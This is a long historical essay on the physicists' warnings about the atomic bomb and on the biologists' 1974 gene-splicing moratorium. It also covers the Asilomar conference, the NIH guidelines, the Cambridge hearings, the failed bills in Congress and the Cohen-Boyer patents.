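The physicists' warnings changed almost nothing about the use of the bomb against Japan. Vaynman (2005) notes in *Nuclear Time Capsule* that neither the Interim Committee nor its scientific panel seriously considered the Franck Report's recommendations on international control, although much of what the report predicted came true. According to Ross's summary of his book, Wellerstein doubts that Truman made a real decision to use the bomb at all. Truman inherited a programme that was running without him, and he probably believed that Hiroshima was a military base. After Nagasaki he ordered a stop to further atomic attacks and mentioned the horror of killing so many people. On this account, Truman had not read the scientists' warnings but came to share their revulsion.

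The scientists' influence on what followed is easier to see. Wellerstein credits Truman with keeping the bomb in civilian hands until the Korean War and with helping to establish the habit of not using it. The commission that let him do this existed partly because the scientists had helped defeat the Army's bill. But the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History suggests that Szilard's petition increased the military's distrust of scientists and so contributed to the investigations of the 1950s.

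The Franck committee's idea of keeping account of the world's uranium eventually came into use. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, began sending inspectors to check nuclear material in the early 1960s, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made such checks compulsory for members without nuclear weapons. The five countries the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States, accept inspection only where they choose.

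## Why did biologists halt their own gene-splicing experiments in 1974?

The molecular biologists of the early 1970s were worried about experiments that nobody had done yet and that they could choose not to do. By contrast, the Chicago physicists wrote their report when the bomb was nearly finished and belonged to the Army.

### Cutting, joining and copying DNA

A gene is a stretch of DNA, the long molecule that carries a cell's hereditary instructions. To splice genes, a researcher first cuts DNA with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts at every occurrence of a particular short sequence. One such enzyme, EcoRI, leaves a short single strand hanging from each cut end. Any two pieces cut with EcoRI have matching ends, so a piece of frog DNA will stick to a piece of bacterial DNA. A second enzyme, a ligase, seals the join.

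The researcher then needs a living cell to make copies. Many bacteria carry plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves. If a researcher splices a foreign gene into a plasmid and puts the plasmid into a bacterium, the bacterium's descendants will carry the gene too. The usual host was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The standard laboratory strain had come from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s. *E. coli* also swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so a gene put into it might spread to them.

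The first gene-splicing plan to alarm anyone involved SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Vaccine makers had grown poliovirus in monkey kidney cells and then found SV40 in some lots of the vaccine (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). By 1973, available information on several million recipients showed no change in their cancer rates. But SV40 could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and nobody knew what would happen if gut bacteria carried and multiplied its genes.

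### Pollack's objection and Berg's postponement

Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who later led the call for a pause, wanted to use the tumour virus SV40 to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned the reverse, growing SV40 genes in E. coli. In June 1971 she described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg on 28 June to object to putting tumour virus genes into a bacterium that lives in people. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

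The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that Berg had not planned to put the spliced DNA into bacteria. But Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, a history based partly on archives, shows that Mertz's project was meant to do exactly that.

Berg was annoyed and argued back, then began asking other people. At a summer school in Sicily that year, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, about eighty people discussed the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering over beer until midnight. David Baltimore, a virologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recalled telling Berg not to do the experiment. They thought the probability of harm was small but could not argue that it was zero. By the end of 1971 Berg had decided to postpone the step. His laboratory had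 joined SV40 to a bacterial plasmid that October, but nobody there put the result into a living cell.

Mertz had made up her own mind within a week. When someone at a meeting in August 1972 asked whether she had tried her spliced molecules in E. coli, she said she had destroyed them in an autoclave, a steam steriliser.

These decisions are some of the best evidence in this case that the scientists' concern was sincere. Berg and Mertz made them before the public had heard of the subject, and the suspension gave other scientists an opening to clone genes first. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for an AI safety institute, quotes Pollack as saying that he was free to worry because he did not need the technique. If he had been using it, he thought, he would probably have found a reason not to worry.

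In January 1973 Berg brought about 100 scientists to the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss the hazards of tumour viruses. They found no evidence that any known virus caused human cancer. Some complained about the cost of precautions. Francis Black of Yale said that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research would save. Berg then had his own staff tested. All of them had antibodies to SV40, which meant they had already been exposed to the virus, but none had fallen ill.

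### A method that anyone could use

Berg's group had used several enzymes and considerable skill to join DNA. In 1972 Mertz and Ronald Davis, a colleague at Stanford, found that the enzyme EcoRI cut DNA so that it had matching ends, which made the job much easier. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, whose laboratory had isolated EcoRI, then worked with Stanley Cohen of Stanford, who had a suitable plasmid. By March 1973 they had spliced together two plasmids carrying antibiotic resistance and shown that E. coli would copy the result. Berg said the new method "made it possible for anybody to do anything", according to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), an account of the affair in the history magazine Distillations.

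Boyer described the work in June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual research meeting in New Hampshire. By one account, he had promised Cohen to keep quiet about it. That afternoon two younger researchers from Cambridge, England, one of them Edward Ziff, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. The participants discussed them for about half an hour the next morning, shortly before the meeting ended. They voted overwhelmingly to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem, and by a smaller majority to publish their request.

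The letter became milder between draft and print. In the draft, Singer and Soll (1973) wrote that certain hybrid molecules "are potentially hazardous" to laboratory workers and the public. In the version published in Science that September, they wrote that such molecules "may prove hazardous" and that the experiments might also help relieve human health problems. Ziff issued his own warning in Britain, and The Spectator (1973) noted that he was careful to call the risks hypothetical.

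Even a mild warning could meet resistance. Cohen and Boyer's draft paper on splicing frog DNA into bacteria included a sentence asking readers to consider the possible biohazards. They removed it after a reviewer called it "ridiculous."

The frog experiment shows how fast the field was moving. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, did it with Cohen and Boyer without telling Berg, who was quite upset. Morrow had seen what happened to Mertz, and he chose frog genes partly because they were much less likely to worry anyone. Meanwhile, strangers kept telephoning Berg for materials to use in what he called "horror" experiments, and he found that they had not thought about the dangers at all. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that some of the scientists requesting plasmids were planning the kind of tumour virus experiment he had given up, and Berg said he was "really shocked."

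### What the Berg letter asked for

The Academy passed the question to Berg at Singer's suggestion. On 17 April 1974 he met six colleagues at MIT, including Baltimore and James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure and then director of Cold Spring Harbor. Berg remembered the geneticist Norton Zinder saying that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. Baltimore (2022) recalled that they produced the statement in one day. Cohen, Boyer and two others signed it later, and Berg presented it at a press conference on 18 July.

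The letter, published in Science on 26 July as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, sorted experiments as follows:

| Experiment | Request |
|---|---|
| Type 1: making new plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes which their strain lacks, or that combine resistances to medically useful antibiotics in a way not found in nature | Do not start |
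| Type 2: joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself | Do not start |
| Joining animal DNA to plasmids or to the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria | Weigh carefully and do not undertake lightly |
| Other gene splicing, such as joining DNA from harmless bacteria | No restriction |

Work like Morrow's could therefore continue, although the signers noted that many animal cells contain sequences also found in certain tumour viruses. Baltimore later explained that the decision not to press the case against animal DNA was partly tactical. The case against the first two types was obvious enough for people to accept readily, but the case against animal DNA was vaguer and would have made the whole statement harder to accept. Richard Roblin, another member of the group, gave a more scientific reason. They had some idea how a tumour virus might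 behave in a bacterium but no idea how unknown pieces of DNA might, and he thought their caution should follow what they knew.

The signers did not mention biological weapons or the genetic engineering of humans, which had troubled Mertz more than accidents had. They asked the NIH to set up a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

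### Why they did it

*The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), a retrospective by two of the main participants, gives protecting laboratory workers, the public and the environment as the primary motive. Berg and Singer had an obvious interest in saying so, but what they did before 1974 supports them. Berg has said that most of the committee thought the experiments carried little or no risk, but that none could put the risk at zero. The signers also gave up work of their own. Baltimore set aside studies of poliovirus that used the new technique, and Cohen had been moving resistance genes between species, which was close to what Type 1 ruled out.

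The biologists also had the atomic bomb and the Vietnam War in mind, some more than others. Mertz said that she started thinking about the atomic bomb and did not want to create "a monster that killed a million people". She had come from MIT, where young scientists were protesting against the military use of research. Baltimore has also connected his actions to the politics of the time. The link is weaker for Berg, who studied Einstein's letter to Roosevelt only after his own letter had come out, when he was looking for a precedent to guide the next step.

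Fear of lawsuits probably had little to do with the 1974 letter. The evidence usually cited for it comes from the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where lawyers warned that an injured technician might sue the head of the laboratory. Berg recalled that some of the scientists turned pale. One of the lawyers, Roger Dworkin, had written to Berg to ask for a place on the programme, which suggests that liability was not the organisers' main concern.

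It is harder to say how much the signers wanted to act before the government did. Boyer, who signed, later said that the attempt at Asilomar to regulate science from within, so as to avoid government regulation, struck him as self-serving. In 1976 Singer wrote that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation". Both remarks concern events after the letter. Accounts of what Baltimore said differ. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, reports him as warning that if scientists could not agree, the issue would be taken out of their hands. In Fredrickson's account of Baltimore's opening speech at Asilomar, he said that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. If these are versions of the same remark, Krimsky's is about keeping regulators away, while Fredrickson's is about responsibility.

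By 1974, an article in Science had already pointed out that research might be curtailed if the public came to doubt scientists' responsibility. But the letter's signers asked a federal agency, the NIH, to oversee them, which would be an odd way to keep the government out, even if the NIH was friendly and relied on scientists' advice. One critic, Irving Crawford, complained that they had issued an open invitation to a new bureaucracy. The fear of legislation seems most likely to have grown after the letter made gene splicing a public matter.

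### Why the pause held

Berg and Singer say that the moratorium was "universally observed", and later histories mostly repeat this. Nobody inspected laboratories, so the claim rests largely on the word of the organisers and the lack of any known breach. It is still plausible because, as Fredrickson points out, scientists get credit for a discovery only by publishing it with the evidence, so anyone who secretly did a forbidden experiment would have gained little from it.

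The field was small, and many of its leaders had signed Berg's letter. The letter also had the Academy's backing, whereas Szilard's pact of 1939 had failed partly because the French saw only two refugees behind it. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, researchers in Europe and the United States had heard in May and June what the letter would contain, and generally agreed with it.

Biologists also depended on one another for materials. In 1973 and 1974 they were still asking colleagues for plasmids, and Boyer's laboratory was a major source of EcoRI, although Berg later said that all the ingredients were on sale. Whoever supplied the material could ask what it was for. In 1971 Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, had been unwilling to share a hybrid virus containing SV40 genes unless recipients acknowledged the hazards and took precautions. Watson, who wanted samples, threatened to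 complain to the NIH director, Science and Congress. Lewis sent the samples the following month, but the NIH eventually adopted the kind of agreement he had asked for.

Funders also supported the signers. On the day of the press conference, the director of the NIH promised prompt action on the recommendations, and in Britain the Medical Research Council set up a working party. Baltimore estimated that the NIH paid for more than 90 percent of the research at the time. The NIH did not make anyone observe the pause, but few biologists would have wanted to offend it.

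The letter set no end date for the pause, which was to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and had settled some of the outstanding questions. But it promised a meeting, so biologists had a specific event to wait for. Watson had suggested the meeting partly to keep the delay short, and it took place seven months later. Stopping two kinds of experiment for about half a year was a much smaller sacrifice than giving them up, and biologists could do plenty of other gene splicing in the meantime.

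### The case against

Philip Abelson, the editor of Science, worried that the debate would alarm the public needlessly and might lead to harmful restrictions on all research. Some scientists opposed any moratorium because they thought free inquiry should have no limits. Bernard Davis, a bacteriologist at Harvard, objected on scientific grounds. He argued to Berg in September 1974 that gut bacteria must be picking up foreign DNA all the time, and that if the resulting hybrids had any advantage they would already be everywhere. He thought only the laboratory workers were at risk.

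Watson had reportedly been critical of Berg's planned experiment in 1971, and he signed the letter in 1974. By the time of the Asilomar conference, however, he wanted the moratorium lifted with or without guidelines and thought he had been a "jackass" to sign. He later called the pause "a silly emotional response". He argued that nobody could measure the risks, so there was no sensible way to regulate them, and in 1979 he wrote that he would not spend a penny looking for the diseases people feared. He admitted that he also had a more personal reason. He had been depressed because he could not see when his laboratory could start its experiments.

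Davis and Watson turned out to be right about the danger. By 1995 scientists had done millions of gene-splicing experiments, and Berg and Singer conceded there was no documented harm to public health. Berg still thought caution had been sensible when there were no data. That seems fair, since Davis's argument was good but untested in 1974.

Other critics thought the signers had kept too much control. Time praised Baltimore in 1974 for "an act of bold leadership", but the activist group Science for the People asked why the experimenters should be "prosecutor, judge, and jury" at their own trial. In *Gene Implantation*, the group complained that the signers had not consulted the public, public health experts, or the laboratory workers who actually did the experiments. The complaint about the workers is hard to dismiss, given what blood tests had found in Berg's own laboratory.

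## Did the moratorium prevent laws on gene splicing?

Congress never passed a law regulating gene-splicing research, but the moratorium itself cannot have done much to prevent one, because it ended in February 1975 and members of Congress introduced most of their bills in 1977. Publicity about the pause was also one of the reasons they wanted a law. The federal guidelines that followed the pause and the scientists' lobbying mattered more. Berg and Singer have since given the scientists who spoke up early part of the credit for the lack of a law.

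### The conference at Asilomar

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause and on what terms. According to Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH that year, Berg drew up the final invitation list himself. It had some 90 Americans and 60 people from twelve other countries. Nearly all of them were leading molecular biologists, and nobody represented an organisation. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended.

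Few of the participants knew much about infectious disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection, later called them "a bunch of innocents abroad". When he asked members of one expert panel to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that could cause an epidemic, they sheepishly admitted that they had too little.

The organisers kept the meeting to questions of safety. Berg and Singer write that they deliberately left out the ethics of engineering plants, animals and people, partly because they had too little time and partly because such uses seemed remote. Participants did talk about biological warfare, according to Distillations, but the organisers did not mention weapons in their final report. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) mentioned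 commerce only to say that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems later. Science for the People, the activist group that had criticised the 1974 letter, sent an open letter, signed by several working molecular biologists, asking the conference to continue the moratorium until the public had a say. The participants received copies but did not formally discuss it.

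On the third evening a panel of lawyers spoke. Alexander Capron, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the scientists that they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", because that was a decision for society. Roger Dworkin, who had warned them about lawsuits, also suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up with the final say over their research. Fredrickson thinks that this made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement.

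The organisers stayed up most of the night writing a statement. The next morning Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, proposed a vote on the words "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over". Nearly everyone agreed. Just before lunch Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole statement, and only four or five people voted against it, among them Watson and Stanley Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support a statement without seeing the wording. The scientists probably agreed less than the vote count implies, since Anderson, who had not had time to think the statement through, voted in favour to leave the matter open.

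### Matching the precautions to the risk

The main idea of the Asilomar statement was that the precautions for an experiment should be as strict as its estimated risk required. Precautions could be physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air. They could also be biological, which meant using bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they would be unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Berg and colleagues set out four levels:

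| Risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The hazards are well understood and very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The organism is new but unlikely to spread differently or cause worse disease | No sucking up liquids by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces a spray |
| Moderate | The organism might well cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, lower air pressure than outside, weakened bacteria and plasmids |
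| High | The harm could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria and plasmids |

They wanted scientists to put off a few experiments altogether, including any that spliced the genes of highly dangerous microbes or of toxins.

In a shotgun experiment, a biologist chops up all of an animal's DNA and puts the pieces at random into *E. coli* to find one gene. The organisers thought DNA from warm-blooded animals was more likely than other DNA to contain hidden viruses that could harm people, so a shotgun experiment with mouse DNA needed the moderate level, with weakened bacteria. One with frog DNA needed only the low level. Once the biologist had purified the mouse gene, knew what it did and judged it harmless, work on it could also move to the low level. The classification was partly guesswork, and the organisers said they expected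 to revise it as they learned more.

The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which the 1974 letter had asked for, met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules. It then spent most of the year writing its own version. When the chairman telephoned in December to say the committee had finished, Fredrickson said he wanted a public hearing. Fredrickson recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that many people resented this. He held the hearing in February 1976 and issued the guidelines on 23 June. In announcing the guidelines, the National Institutes of Health (1976) acknowledged that they set stricter conditions for research than the Asilomar recommendations had.

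The guidelines had four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains that EK1 meant the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, with standard plasmids. For EK2, researchers had to show in the laboratory that no more than about one in 100 million of the spliced genes would survive outside special conditions. EK3 required the same result in tests on animals or people.

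The mouse experiment now needed P3 and EK2. By January 1977 the NIH had certified only three combinations of bacteria and plasmids or viruses as EK2. If the mouse DNA was at least 99 percent pure and free of harmful genes before splicing, the biologist could drop one level on either scale. With monkey DNA the same shotgun experiment needed either P4 and EK2 or P3 and EK3. Nobody had yet produced an EK3 system, so the experiment could be done only in the few P4 laboratories.

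The NIH also banned some experiments, including any release of spliced organisms into the environment. At first, the guidelines applied only to researchers funded by the NIH. Other federal agencies soon adopted them for the work they funded, and most companies chose to comply, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982).

### The public hearings in Cambridge

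Newspapers had paid little attention to gene splicing before Asilomar, but afterwards, Time reported, they ran scare headlines. Senator Edward Kennedy held a hearing two months after the conference and complained that the scientists were making public policy in private.

The best-known local dispute began in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. The city council held its first hearing on 23 June 1976, the day the NIH issued its guidelines. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had long antagonized Harvard. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records him telling the university's scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room, including him, did not understand their abbreviations. A protester held up a sign reading "No recombination without representation!", according to Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*.

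Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that on 7 July the council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. Harvard and MIT agreed to observe it, and the council later extended it by four months. The council also set up a board of citizens to study the question. Many people wanted the board to include supporters, opponents and neutral residents, but the city manager wrote in a City of Cambridge (1976) memorandum that he had rejected this because it would create antagonism. The members he chose included a doctor, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon manufacturer and a nun who worked as a nurse. According to Cambridge Day, none of them had done biological research.

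The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. It decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. On 7 February 1977 the council adopted nearly all of the board's recommendations. Time reported that the council had overruled Vellucci, but the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) records nine votes in favour and none against, so he must have voted for it.

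Under the ordinance, a Cambridge biologist could do the mouse experiment at P3 and EK2 but not the monkey experiment, because the council banned everything that needed stricter containment. Laboratories also had to check, as far as they could, whether the bacteria survived in their workers' guts. A new city committee reviewed every proposal, and the city could fine a violator $200 a day or close the laboratory.

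Many Harvard biologists bitterly resented the delay. In *Red Tape and DNA*, a June 1978 student newspaper report, Chira writes that researchers in one Harvard laboratory believed they could have made a discovery that a University of California group announced in spring 1977. But the city had shown that laypeople could learn enough in a few months to write workable rules. San Diego, Ann Arbor and Princeton also debated restrictions, and Berg travelled around the country trying to head off what he called "pre-emptive strikes" against the research.

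### The bills in Congress

Senator Dale Bumpers introduced the new Congress's first bill on gene splicing in February 1977, and Representative Richard Ottinger introduced a companion bill in the House. Ottinger wanted to punish violations of the guidelines with prison or fines of up to $50,000. Distillations counts sixteen bills by 1978, while Fredrickson counts twelve in the Congress of 1977 and 1978.

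Kennedy's bill was the most ambitious. Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that it would have created an eleven-member national commission, including six members who were not biologists, to license and regulate laboratories. The main House bill was milder. Zimmerman, a congressional aide, describes it in *The Recombinant DNA Act* as a two-year interim measure to extend the NIH's safety rules to private laboratories. Both bills got through committee, but neither reached the floor. A narrower bill in 1980 would only have required companies and other private researchers to notify the government of their work, and it did not pass either.

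One reason for this was the scientists' lobbying. In February 1977 the NIH invited leading scientists to hear selected passages from the proposed laws, including the heavy penalties, and Fredrickson recalled that within two weeks they were no longer indifferent. That June, 137 people at the Gordon Conference, the annual meeting that had issued the first public warning in 1973, signed a letter to Congress against Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Berg wrote to a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, found it ironic that some of the people who first raised the alarm were now working to weaken the law it had inspired.

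But Harvard wanted a federal law, as long as it stopped cities like Cambridge from setting stricter rules. Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. The chairman of a House committee asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill. Kennedy, however, wanted to let local governments set stricter rules than Washington's. Chira suggests that this disagreement may have been one reason his bill stalled. By June 1978 people on Capitol Hill were saying that he might withdraw it, and he eventually did.

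Congress also had less and less reason to act. Most federally funded work already came under the guidelines, and biologists were doing hundreds of experiments without any sign of harm. When Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, released new guidelines in December 1978, he told regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration to use their existing powers to extend the guidelines to private laboratories. This covered much of what the House bill was meant to do. The lobbying, the reassuring data and the quarrel over local rules all came in the same eighteen months, so it's not possible to say how much each contributed.

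### What the scientists learned, and how the NIH loosened the rules

In June 1977 the NIH held a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, on the safety of *E. coli* K-12, this time with experts on infection. They concluded that foreign DNA was very unlikely to make K-12 cause an epidemic. The strain could not establish itself in a healthy human gut, and modified bacteria seemed to compete poorly with ordinary ones.

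Some of this had been available two years earlier at Asilomar, where Anderson and a British colleague presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but most participants had no time to absorb such details. Fredrickson later wrote that, given another chance, the molecular biologists would surely have consulted other specialists sooner.

Biologists also found in 1977 that animal genes are full of interruptions, which the cell must remove from its copy of the gene before it can make a protein. Bacteria mostly lack these interruptions and the means of removing them, so *E. coli* could seldom make a working mouse protein from an unaltered piece of mouse DNA.

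The NIH also tested something close to the worst case. It put the genes of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli* to find out whether the bacteria could pass on the infection. In a related experiment, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) compared the bare DNA with the complete virus. When injected into mice, the DNA was ten thousand to a hundred thousand times less infectious than the virus. Mice that ate the DNA did not become infected, which was reassuring because swallowing was the most likely route for an accident.

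Other scientists found the tests less clear, and argued in Nature in December 1979 that the polyoma results pointed to a risk. The microbiologist Stuart Levy found that supposedly disabled strains of *E. coli* survived in people better than expected. The critics were right that the evidence was mixed, but weakened bacteria that survive are dangerous only if they also carry something harmful and spread, which nobody had observed.

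The first big revision of the guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. The NIH exempted many experiments that it now judged harmless and relaxed the precautions for others. The advisory committee also gained fourteen new members, six of whom were not biologists. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the physical containment for much of the work with K-12, which researchers used in about 80 percent of all studies. In July 1981 it exempted that work from the guidelines. A biologist could then do the mouse experiment, which had required P3 and EK2 five years earlier, in K-12 with no federal restrictions on gene splicing.

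In April 1981 Baltimore, who had helped write the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell of Stanford proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. Johnson, writing in 1982, shows that the advisory committee rejected the idea, although Distillations says the guidelines became voluntary in 1981. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a simpler version that remained compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. In June it decided against banning the use of gene splicing to develop biological weapons, reasoning that the 1972 international convention already covered this.

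Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT and a member of Science for the People, suspected that the NIH wanted to weaken its guidelines before Congress could write them into law. The NIH replied that it had begun the revision before members of Congress drafted the bills then under discussion. Fredrickson's account supports this, dating the start to January 1977, a month before the first bill. King's complaint that the NIH had no programme for measuring the risks was stronger. The agency proposed one only in April 1979, three months after first relaxing the guidelines.

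### Did the scientists' openness keep the law away?

Berg and Singer argue that because the scientists had been frank, officials trusted them and were willing to adopt strict rules that could be relaxed later. They note that regulators often leave rules in place after a risk has turned out to be small. The NIH did rewrite its guidelines several times between 1978 and 1982, and Congress would have found it much harder to keep amending a statute.

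It is less clear that the scientists' openness kept Congress from legislating. British scientists observed the same pause, yet a statutory regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, came to control gene splicing there, so openness alone does not seem to have been enough. In the United States, the biologists' warning helped set off the demand for laws that they then had to fight. Baltimore has said that things "would have been a lot worse had we not done what we did". He may be right, because the new method was already public and somebody else would probably have raised the alarm, perhaps less calmly.

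The critics focus less on whether a law passed than on who made the decisions. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky objected to how the Asilomar organisers chose participants, limited the discussion and handled dissent. He thought they could have asked health and environmental organisations to nominate people, though he admitted that they might then have lost control of the issues. The first advisory committee was similarly narrow. Of the fourteen members Singer lists in 1976, only one, from a school of public affairs, was not a scientist or doctor.

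The historian Susan Wright has made the most serious accusation. According to Grist's summary of her research, one scientist at a meeting to plan tests of the risks said that using known pathogens would make more sense scientifically but would take them "politically in the wrong direction". Another said, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology". This is good reason to believe that the scientists chose their tests partly with public opinion in mind. Wright also points out that the weakened bacteria carrying polyoma genes gave some test animals tumours. Grist says that nobody published the disturbing results in a major journal, which is doubtful, because scientists were arguing about the polyoma experiments in Nature in 1979. Wright's findings don't show that the research was dangerous, and the feared harm had still not appeared when Berg and Singer looked back in 1995.

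*Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025), an essay in Science for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, argues that the conference's main legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, and that this may win them freedom for a while but eventually breeds distrust. In 1995, Berg and Singer instead blamed opposition to genetically modified food on scientific illiteracy and called for better science teaching. If Hurlbut is right, teaching will not be enough, because people object to having had no part in the decision. The dispute is hard to settle because many things besides a four-day conference have shaped opinion about genetic engineering.

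The Cambridge case gives some support to both sides. Residents with no training judged the danger and reached rules close to the scientists' own, so there was no need to keep the public out, and the scientists had not misjudged the precautions badly. But the residents mostly answered the biologists' question of how to contain the bacteria. Ethan Signer, a biologist at MIT, said on television in 1977 that the real issue was "whether we should do this stuff in the first place". Neither the conference nor the citizens' board spent much time on that question.

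In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos of Rice University held an anniversary meeting at Asilomar, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology", and this time biological weapons were on the programme. Campos admires how the 1975 participants disagreed and changed their minds while the science was unsettled. In 2026 he wrote about the Cambridge hearing in "Recombining Representation", an essay in Science. In presenting the essay, Rice University credits the citizens' rules with helping to make Cambridge a world centre of biotechnology. Companies may well have liked knowing what the city would allow, but Harvard and MIT would surely have attracted many of them anyway.

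## Did the biologists who warned profit from gene splicing?

Stanford University had already applied for a patent on gene splicing when the scientists at Asilomar voted to end the pause in February 1975. The named inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed the 1974 letter asking for the pause. Paul Berg, who ran the conference, knew about the application but did not mention it to the meeting. Boyer later became rich from the technique. These facts may raise the suspicion that money influenced the biologists' warning, and the first thing to check is the order of events.

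| Date | Safety | Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| April–May 1974 | Berg's committee meets on 17 April and decides to ask for a pause | A newspaper report on 20 May prompts Stanford to consider a patent |
| June–July 1974 | The committee announces the pause on 18 July | Cohen reports the invention to Stanford's licensing office on 24 June |
| November 1974 | The pause is in force | Stanford applies for the patent on 4 November |
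| February 1975 | The Asilomar conference ends the pause | Stanford staff discuss whether to drop the application |
| 1976 | The NIH issues its guidelines in June | Boyer and Robert Swanson found Genentech in April |
| 1978 | The NIH announces looser guidelines in December | Genentech and its partners make human insulin in bacteria in September |
| 1980–81 | The NIH exempts most of the work from its guidelines in July 1981 | The Patent Office grants the first patent on 2 December 1980, and Stanford starts selling licences in 1981 |

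### How Stanford came to apply

The idea of patenting gene splicing came from Niels Reimers, who ran Stanford's licensing office. On 20 May 1974 the New York Times reported that Cohen, Boyer and John Morrow had copied frog genes in bacteria, and that "bacterial factories" might one day make insulin. The article did not mention hazards. In *Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing and the Cohen/Boyer Cloning Patents* (1998), an interview recorded in 1997, Reimers recalled that he telephoned Cohen, who wanted no patents. Reimers told him that no company would pay to develop a drug without some protection from competitors, and that Stanford could use its licences to make companies follow safety rules. According to Yi, whose history draws on the licensing office's files, Cohen gave way to the argument that universities should not leave all the profit from their research to private industry.

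American law gave inventors a year after publication to apply for a patent, and Cohen and Boyer had published their first paper in November 1973. Stanford filed a week before the deadline, but publication had already ruled out patents abroad.

The application covered both the method of copying spliced genes in living cells and the products made with it. Stanford divided the claims into three patents (Bera 2009, *The story of the Cohen–Boyer patents*). The first, granted in 1980, covered the method. The others, granted in 1984 and 1988, covered products made in bacteria and in more complex cells such as yeast. Reimers said that the claim to complex cells rested on the single word "cell" in the original text. Anyone in the United States who wanted to make a drug by gene splicing would therefore need a licence from Stanford, though Stanford did not charge academic researchers.

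Stanford was open with the government about the application. In August 1974 Reimers wrote to the NIH's patent manager that the university would take care to prevent misuse of the invention, but he conceded that the main safeguard was scientists' own restraint. He also asked an outside scientist, whose name he could not later remember, to review a draft. The reviewer predicted considerable royalties but called the application "somewhat ill-conceived" because it passed over other people's contributions. The reviewer also thought it would reflect badly on the university's ideals of public service.

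### What Berg knew, and why he kept quiet

Yi writes that Reimers approached Berg as well as Cohen after the newspaper report, and that Berg had reservations about patenting academic work. So Berg may have known in 1974 that Stanford was interested in a patent. He certainly knew about the application by early 1975. Stanford's patent attorney had asked Cohen and Boyer's co-authors to sign statements that they were not inventors. Morrow, a former student of Berg's, refused. On 23 January he wrote to Cohen and Boyer to ask how they could patent work that the NIH had mostly paid for, and he wrote to Berg the same day.

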